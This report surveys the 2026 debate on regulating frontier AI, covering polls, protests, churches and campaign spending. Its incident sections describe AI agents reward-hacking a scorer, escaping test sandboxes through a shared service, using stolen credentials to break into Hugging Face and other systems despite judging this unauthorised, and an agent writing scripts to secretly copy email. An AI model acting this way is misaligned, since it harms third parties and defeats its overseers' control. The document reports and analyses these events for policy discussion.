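# Public pressure to regulate AI and the international debate on limiting powerful systems

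## The risks, the events of 2026 and where states meet

The debate over regulating powerful AI is about how far governments should restrain a small number of computer systems and the few companies that build them. For a long time it was mostly a subject for researchers and officials. In 2026 it became part of ordinary politics, as voters, protesters, churches and some of the industry's own leaders asked for limits, and states disagreed openly about which limits, if any, they would accept. To follow the debate, readers need to know a few terms and the accidents of that year, especially an attack in July that no human ordered.

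### Frontier models and agents

An AI model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from large amounts of data, whereas older software followed instructions written by a person. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing code or answering medical questions. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, so a model that qualified last year may not qualify this year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. That cost largely explains why so few companies try.

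Developers first train a model on a huge body of data and then refine it, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want. A model can learn to collect the reward without doing the work. Engineers call this old weakness reward hacking, and it caused much of what happened in July.

An AI agent is a model that can use tools with limited human oversight. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after each answer, an agent is given a goal and keeps taking steps towards it, such as running commands, opening web pages or sending messages, until it finishes or something stops it. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task, so "700 agents" means 700 separate running copies of perhaps only one or two models.

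In this debate, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all fields. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general, so the two senses are easy to confuse.

### Three sources of harm

People already use AI for fraud, fake intimate images and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Biological and chemical weapons are the graver worry. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It remains hard to judge whether a lack of materials and laboratory skill would still stop the novice.

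Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They treat it as a kind of malfunction, alongside everyday unreliability such as invented facts and faulty code, so it can happen without anyone intending harm. Using evidence from before December 2025, they concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined it more broadly, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition can include cases where people later regain control.

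AI can also cause wider social damage, even when every system works as intended and every user means well. Employers may need fewer people. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Public information may become less reliable as machine-made text and images spread, and people who rely on AI may check its answers less. Deliberate propaganda counts as misuse, though the distinction may not matter to a reader who can no longer tell what is true. The review calls this group "systemic risks", a phrase the European Union's AI law uses differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models.

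Different risks call for different remedies. A filter that blocks requests for malware helps against misuse but not unemployment. Most proposals for limiting frontier models target extreme risk, meaning very large-scale harm such as mass-casualty weapons, crippling cyberattacks or loss of human control. They therefore address misuse and loss of control far more than unemployment.

Governments deciding on such proposals face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench useless rules, but harm may occur while governments wait for proof. Until mid-2026, much of the evidence on loss of control came from laboratory studies and theory.

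### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company's production systems, carrying out the intrusion from start to finish. The company's log of the attacker's actions held more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that the agents were its own.

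OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a short piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company reduced safeguards during the test to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to have no open internet access and no contact with one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents working on the 198 caused most of the trouble, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages came from that group.

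The sandboxes shared one service, which supplied software packages. Agents found they could leave notes there for each other, and the notes grew into a message board. They then used flaws in the same service to reach the public internet. There they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and combined these with previously unknown security flaws to enter the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the server units that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform.

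The best figures for the size of the swarm come from outside OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the episode for METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that work on AI risk, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents divided the labour, and one of them issued around a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods.

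OpenAI says that a primary driver of the attack was the agents' search for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted information about the automated scorer. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so hundreds of them went on looking for ways to fake a legitimate solution. The scorer made no such check. OpenAI agrees on this point and adds that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. In some of their reasoning, the agents noted that the action was probably unauthorised, but they carried on.

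OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. Engineers repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

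Strict safeguards can also hinder the investigation of attacks, which complicates the case for them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' filters blocked the work because attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. The company instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The investigation's totals are estimates. The investigators, from METR and Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates under review and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. Still, the victim's log is independent evidence of the attack's scale, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it.

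OpenAI also argues that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the behaviour. That is a fair point about ChatGPT, but it is less reassuring about frontier development, because companies test their newest models before release, sometimes with safeguards off, as happened here.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts the episode among "significant loss of control events". It does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control. It comes close to meeting the UN panel's definition, since nobody at OpenAI constrained or stopped the agents for more than a week, although this was partly because nobody there understood what they were doing. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". The February finding that systems lacked the relevant capabilities now looks too reassuring, but the July record contains no case of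 people trying and failing to switch agents off.

### Other incidents of 2026

In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, an article on a small trade site, Cross (2026) counts five cases between July and August, including the Hugging Face attack, in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and reached the computers of real organisations. Cross also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%.

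The Australian case concerns the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia opened a forensic investigation. The outlet says this happened during testing, though on a real server.

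In October an outside experiment went wrong in a similar way. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account that relays reporting from the security outlet BleepingComputer, reports 36,411 requests within three hours to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

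Other cases come from ordinary use, with no test involved:

- In March an agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without permission. An employee followed it, and for nearly two hours staff without authorisation could reach sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta found no misuse of user data.
- In November Meta employees complained that the company's Muse agent had read their private messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta spoke of isolated incidents. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports this from Reuters, together with a finding by the security company NewCore that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to get into its staff's accounts. All 31 failed.

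Some alarms involved no breach. On 18 November, Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase had outages the same month, and the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's theory that "SI" was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies attributed the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem.

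Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, just after OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. California sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that the company had admitted in an internal investigation to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. According to the Czech report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (Centrum.cz), OpenAI rejects the accusations as framed and objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. These numbers measure different things, and a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents, so they are a poor guide to which developer is the most careless.

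### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A binding rule is a duty, set by law or treaty, that carries legal consequences if broken. The standard example is the EU's AI Act, which the companies it covers must follow whether or not they agree. *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Act as one of the few binding frameworks in force anywhere.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a developer typically says what precautions it will take if its model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. The company can rewrite such a promise, even if it is detailed and sincere.

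Between states, too, a treaty binds the countries that ratify it, but a summit declaration is not binding. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and India. The next is in Geneva in June 2027. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026. The UN has worked for much longer on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. In an interview with Goldberg for the podcast Global Dispatches, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces that work to a 2013 human rights report. Talks followed in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already has protocols on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons.

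| Forum | Who takes part | Can it produce binding law? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | No. Summits produce declarations and voluntary commitments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil groups | No. States would have to negotiate a treaty separately |
| US-China dialogue on AI | The two governments | Not by itself. The two could sign a binding agreement, which would cover only them |
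| UN weapons talks (Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons) | States that have joined the convention, with others as observers | Yes, through a new protocol, but only by consensus and only for states that accept it |

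## What surveys say the public wants

Opinion polls are the most direct measure of public pressure on governments over AI, but they are easy to misread. Headlines often conflate four things: worry about AI, a wish for more regulation, support for a particular limit, and salience, meaning how much an issue affects a person's vote. Someone for whom AI has low salience may want strict rules for frontier models but still choose a candidate based on fuel prices.

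Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on an early October survey in which 40% of voters felt more anxious than hopeful about AI and 27% felt more hopeful. Two-thirds (66%) wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. A third named a new federal agency among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, so advocates and sceptics of regulation can both cite the survey accurately.

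Navigator is a partisan project run by two Democratic polling firms with an advisory committee of progressive strategists. It also writes guidance for advocates, though AI is only one of its many subjects.

### Worry about AI

In October 2026 a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems as it grows, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

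Opinion of AI had worsened well before the attack on Hugging Face. The polling firm RMG Research has asked voters several times whether programs such as ChatGPT are good or bad for America. According to Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), 48% said good and 28% said bad in July 2025, but by March 2026 each answer had 39%. The two answers had also been almost level in June 2023, so the optimism of 2025 may have been the exception.

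People's opinions of AI do not reliably predict whether they want it regulated. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. Yet Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May survey in which 69% of voters under 30 thought it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Among Republicans, 51% told the ABC pollsters that AI was good for society, but 61% in the Navigator survey wanted more regulation of it, as did 57% of the people who said they love the technology.

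Poll answers about remote dangers depend heavily on wording. Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI regulation, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio with the progressive firm Data for Progress. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. That is nearly double the ABC figure on extinction. The three states may differ from the country, but the more likely explanation is that people can agree AI "could eventually pose a risk" without judging the disaster probable enough to call it a "high risk".

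### The wish for more regulation

Polls consistently find that most Americans want more AI regulation, but the size of the majority depends on the answer options. In April 2026, the survey firm Verasight polled 2,840 US voters for *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026). It found that 91% wanted "some level" of regulation, including 57% who wanted significant regulation. The rest of the 91% may have wanted only light regulation.

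Figures from different pollsters are also a poor guide to change over time. *Industry regulation* (YouGov, 2025) found that 71% of adult citizens wanted AI more regulated in August 2025, while 7% wanted it less regulated. Four months later, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported 60% support for more regulation in a Navigator poll. Support probably did not collapse over the autumn, since the two polls asked different groups different questions. YouGov asked all adult citizens about AI in a list of industries, with separate answers for "much more" and "somewhat more" regulation. Navigator asked registered voters whether there should be more regulation to limit AI's possible negative impact on society, a wording that gives respondents a reason to say yes.

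It is safer to compare polls by the same pollster. In Navigator's polls, support rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. It rose from 63% to 74% among Democrats, 52% to 56% among independents, and 59% to 61% among Republicans. Whether these changes reflect real shifts in opinion depends on how precise the surveys are.

### Testing the six-point rise

A margin of error describes how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of who happened to be sampled. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin is about 0.98 divided by the square root of n, so a sample of 1,000 has a margin of about 3.1 percentage points.

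Real samples contain too few of some groups, such as young men, and too many of others. Pollsters correct this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily. The correction costs precision because the result then leans harder on fewer people. Suppose that a poll of 1,000 has a stated margin of 3.7 points. Running the formula backwards gives

n = (0.98 ÷ 0.037)² ≈ 700

so the poll is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 700, even though 1,000 people answered. The ratio of the two numbers, here about 1.4, is the design effect.

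This loss of effective sample size is common and often larger. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.82 for an October survey of 1,289 voters, which leaves an effective sample of about 700 and a margin of error of 3.7 points. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo's *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (2026) reports a margin of 3.84 points on 1,000 interviews, which implies an effective sample of about 650. *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, an institute that advocates AI regulation, reports a margin of 4.2 points on 1,007 respondents, which implies an effective sample of about 540.

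Navigator interviewed 1,000 registered voters in December, and Navigator Research (2026) puts each of its survey waves at approximately 1,000. To test a change between two surveys, one has to combine the uncertainty of both. With 1,000 people each time, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0215

or about 2.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.2 points on the change. Six points is more than that, so the rise exceeds sampling error.

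That calculation understates the margin of error because it treats the surveys as simple random samples. Navigator's stated margin of 3.1 points for December is the margin for an unweighted sample of 1,000, so it doesn't account for weighting. If each survey had an effective sample of 700, the margin on the change would be 5.0 points, and the six-point rise would still exceed it. The rise would fall within the margin only if the effective samples were below about 500. This could happen if Navigator had asked only half its respondents the question, as it does with some questions. Rounding adds some uncertainty, since a reported rise of six points could be anything from five to seven.

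So support for regulation probably rose, though the true increase could be as small as one or two points. The party figures are less certain because, with about 350 people per group in each survey, the margin of error on a change is roughly seven points. The 11-point rise among Democrats exceeds that margin, but the changes among independents and Republicans could easily be noise.

Formulas of this kind miss some errors. Navigator recruits from an opt-in online panel, whose members may differ from other voters in ways that weighting cannot correct. If the resulting bias is the same in both surveys, subtracting one result from the other largely removes it, but the effect of a change in the panel's make-up would remain.

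### Who should regulate, and what

Support for "more regulation" leaves open who would regulate AI and what they would do. When pollsters ask who should regulate, they get very different answers depending on how they set up the choice.

*On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports the highest support for a government regulator. It covers surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, with national results for comparison. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), measured support for regulation by a "bipartisan" agency, a word few people would object to. In a Georgia telephone survey for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026), respondents chose between government action and self-regulation by companies.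 None of these sponsors campaigns on AI.

| Poll | Dates and sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | Published July 2026; national figure | For or against a new federal AI agency | 80% for |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, in MediaPost | Published October 2026; US voters | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% for |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 7–15 October 2026; 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | More government regulation, or companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70% for government (82% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans) |
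| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Who should have "a great deal" of responsibility, each rated separately | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| Navigator Research | Early October 2026; about 1,000 registered voters | The three bodies most trusted to regulate | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international body 21% |
| Verasight | April 2026; 2,840 voters | Who should be responsible for AI safety | Companies 43%, government 28%, independent third party 26% |

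People approve of a public regulator when the alternative is no regulator or the companies alone. When they can pick from a list, support shifts from government to outside experts and even to the developers. The Verasight question differs from the others because a respondent can hold a company responsible for the safety of its product and also want an inspector to check it. Still, in January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 63% of American voters lacked confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI properly, although six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly.

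British opinion on self-regulation seems similar. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reports on a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, which found that the public wanted independent regulation and a regulator. The results came out a day after the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future. The other figures in this section describe Americans and don't measure the views of people in Switzerland, the EU or China, who live under different laws and hear different arguments.

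Polls on specific limits are often not about frontier models. The Maryland researchers found that 78% of Americans would require new AI programs to pass a government test if they make important decisions about individuals, such as those on insurance claims, loans and hiring. A small, fairly simple program can make such decisions, so the result is evidence of demand for fairness and privacy but only weak evidence of support for a rule aimed at extreme risk.

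Two of the Maryland proposals relate more closely to the international debate. Large majorities of both parties wanted the United States to work with other nations on treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs and to ban weapons that can fire without a direct human command. Support reached about two-thirds in both parties in nearly all the states and districts surveyed.

Support for working with other countries drops when the question offers an alternative. Fox asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. The Maryland respondents judged whether a treaty was a good idea, whereas Fox's question used the language of national independence, as opponents of a treaty would. A ratification debate would probably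 be framed more like the Fox question.

### Trade-offs and falling behind China

Voters don't seem to be swayed by the usual argument against regulation, that it slows innovation and lets China pull ahead, though pollsters have put it to them rather mildly.

In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox survey in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In May, Fox asked which should come first in regulation, and 80%, including 77% of Republicans, chose protecting the public over promoting innovation. Fox employs one Democratic and one Republican firm to run its polls and has no evident stake in the result. The Human Artistry Campaign has a stake because it represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. *AI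 guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that in a poll the campaign commissioned, guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that American leadership over China in technology is important.

None of these questions requires respondents to assume that caution has a downside. A respondent can choose "careful" in the Fox survey without accepting that China would then take the lead, or that a lead would matter. A harder question would be whether people would still want the rule if Chinese models became better than American ones within a year. Support might hold up, but an eight-in-ten preference for care does not establish that it would.

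CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey whose respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation. This is better evidence than answers to a simple yes-or-no question, because respondents had considered an objection and found some merit in it. However, the survey did not replicate a real campaign, in which opponents would repeat the objection for months.

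Navigator's polling on data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, found that voters much preferred putting conditions on construction to halting it. In December 2025 it tested two replies to the argument that the country should build more data centres for the sake of jobs and competition with China. Both replies criticised the industry. The one that called for building in a way that protected consumers and the environment and made technology companies pay their share beat the argument by 44 points. The one that called for slowing or stopping construction beat it by four.

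The name used for a law can affect survey answers. Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025) reports an experiment from the same month in which each half of the sample saw a different description of President Trump's main budget law. When the question gave only the official title, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, 43% viewed the law unfavourably. When the question also called it "the Republican budget bill", 51% did. This eight-point difference is larger than the whole rise in support for AI regulation over the following ten months. It is a good reason to distrust any comparison in which the wording has changed, and to check the exact question before repeating a figure from a sponsor with a cause.

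### How much AI weighs in a vote

AI rose quickly as a political issue in 2026 but remained well below the top. In Navigator's survey series, the clearest record of this change, the share of voters who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The 14-point rise far exceeds the margin of error for such a change, about three points, so the evidence that AI became more important to voters is stronger than the evidence that support for regulation grew. Most of the rise came after the Hugging Face attack became public in July. This timing is consistent with an effect from the year's incidents, but the election campaign and the industry's own warnings could also explain the rise. By October, voters chose AI about as often as crime and taxes, while inflation, at 61%, was chosen nearly three times as often.

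Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November congressional elections. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and the economy ranked first at 84%. The survey ran from 28 September to 4 October and covered 3,917 registered voters, a much larger sample than most (Pew Research Center, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 2026). Pew's 44% is compatible with Navigator's 21% because Pew let voters call any number of issues very important, while Navigator let them choose only five.

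In September, Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had targeted in his failed run for Congress, launched an organisation that commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide its future. However, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last of the 13 issues voters said they cared about. This result is more believable than those that help the sponsor's case, because it weakens that case. Early in the year, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic firm, had similarly found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance than any other.

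AI looks much more important to voters when a survey question doesn't set it against other issues. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would tell an interviewer that a candidate needs no plan, and the question also asks about jobs, which voters care about anyway. In a Quinnipiac University poll from late September, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This question has a similar weakness, because a real candidate also has a party and a position on taxes, and many of those voters would have supported or opposed the candidate regardless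 of the candidate's position on AI.

Democratic and Republican voters differ more on how much AI matters to their vote than on whether to regulate it. In Hartig's figures, 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their choice, a gap of 20 points. In Navigator's October survey, the gap on wanting more regulation was 13 points. A Republican legislator may therefore face a majority that wants regulation but relatively few voters who will punish inaction. It is also unclear which party those voters would reward, since Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

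Data centres may be the exception, because they give voters something local to oppose. In December 2025 Navigator found that 36% of respondents favoured having one built nearby, 32% opposed it and the rest were unsure. By late September nearly three-quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll opposed AI data centres in their communities. The questions differ, but wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them. Opponents mostly cite electricity, water, noise and the environment. A politician could satisfy them by refusing a building permit, without limiting what frontier models may do.

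## Protests, churches, campaign money and elections

Politicians can ignore opinion surveys unless they expect doing so to bring protests, criticism from churches, well-funded opponents or the loss of their seats. In 2026, people who wanted limits on AI tried all of these forms of pressure. In the United States, some investors and executives who stood to lose from strict rules also spent heavily.

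### Marches in London, San Francisco and Geneva

On Saturday 21 November 2026, hundreds of people marched through central London from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street. Pause AI UK, a group that wants to halt the development of frontier models, organised the march. A News reports placards with messages such as "Just don't build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI of roughly human level). Yeni Şafak quotes three marchers, who all spoke of human extinction. One wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely, and another called for a pause and international regulation.

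In February more than 300 people had walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. By November the protesters were directing their demands at the prime minister instead of the companies. "Hundreds" is too vague to show whether the movement had grown, and neither outlet mentions a government response.

Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported that protesters gathered on 17 September outside the San Francisco conference held annually by the software company Salesforce. The next day a group marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman (2026), who writes for a conservative blog and had no sympathy for the marchers, called the group "small but vocal" in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts,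 Marching Robots*.

Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026) reports that critics of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, met in Geneva in June to discuss AI and inequality. Inequality is part of AI's wider social damage more than an extreme risk, and a counter-summit has no say in what the G7 governments decide.

Opponents of data centres had an easier target in local building permits. In May, for example, people demonstrated at the Utah state Capitol against building a data centre, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). By the end of the year, local campaigns like this had led to official decisions, unlike the marches against frontier models.

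### The Pope and religious voters

Churches can persuade many people that a technical question is a moral one. In May 2025, within days of his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical (a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching) *Rerum novarum* dealt with the condition of workers during the industrial revolution. He said AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. His own encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, makes his concern with AI part of formal Catholic teaching.

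The letter binds no government. The Holy See can speak at the UN as an observer but has no vote in the General Assembly, so the letter can affect policy only through officials and voters who take it seriously. That makes its effect very hard to separate from the effects of other events in 2026.

Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that President Trump needed to listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners if he wanted an AI policy his own voters would embrace (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

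### Two networks of political money

The fight over campaign money grew out of an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, technology companies used their influence with the Trump administration to promote a clause in a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Ynet (2026), in a Hebrew summary of a Politico investigation, describes the attempt as the turning point that provoked organised opposition.

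Both camps then formed super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American federal elections as long as they do not coordinate their spending with candidates.

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, launched in August 2025 and had received about $125.8 million by 29 October 2026. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) traces nearly all of that to five donors: $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), these funders want one federal law that would override state AI laws.

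Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that uses a very large fund to punish candidates who favour rules the industry opposes and reward friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future has one affiliate that supports Democrats, Think Big, and another that supports Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

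Public First started some months later as a counterweight. Its founders are two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart (HR NEWS, 2026). The group wants transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes overriding state laws. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

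Half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic barred the group from spending its gift on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. The restriction may make little difference, because if the gift pays for the group's lobbying and research, the group can spend more of its other income on campaigns. Some of that other income comes from anonymous donors.

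Many of the resulting advertisements did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised a Utah Republican by quoting Trump, and another that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Such advertisements can hardly change what voters think about AI, but they show legislators how much the networks could help or harm them.

### Why the spending totals conflict

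Most published totals are based on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but analysts have added up different things. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million in the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. That sum combines both networks, so it cannot be compared with the figures in Ynet's summary of the Politico investigation, which are $44.4 million for supporters of regulation and $27.9 million for the industry.

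Gage gives the same two figures, taken from a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer. The tracker counts independent expenditures, meaning money spent openly supporting or opposing a candidate without that candidate's involvement. The $44.4 million also includes populist groups outside the Public First network. The count for the industry is higher in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and in Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026), which relays figures from Newsweek.

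| Source | What it counts | For regulation | For the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | The two main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million for both sides together | (included in the joint figure) |
| Gage | Independent expenditures by all AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| NDTV Profit | The two main networks over the midterms as a whole; Public First by its own figures | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
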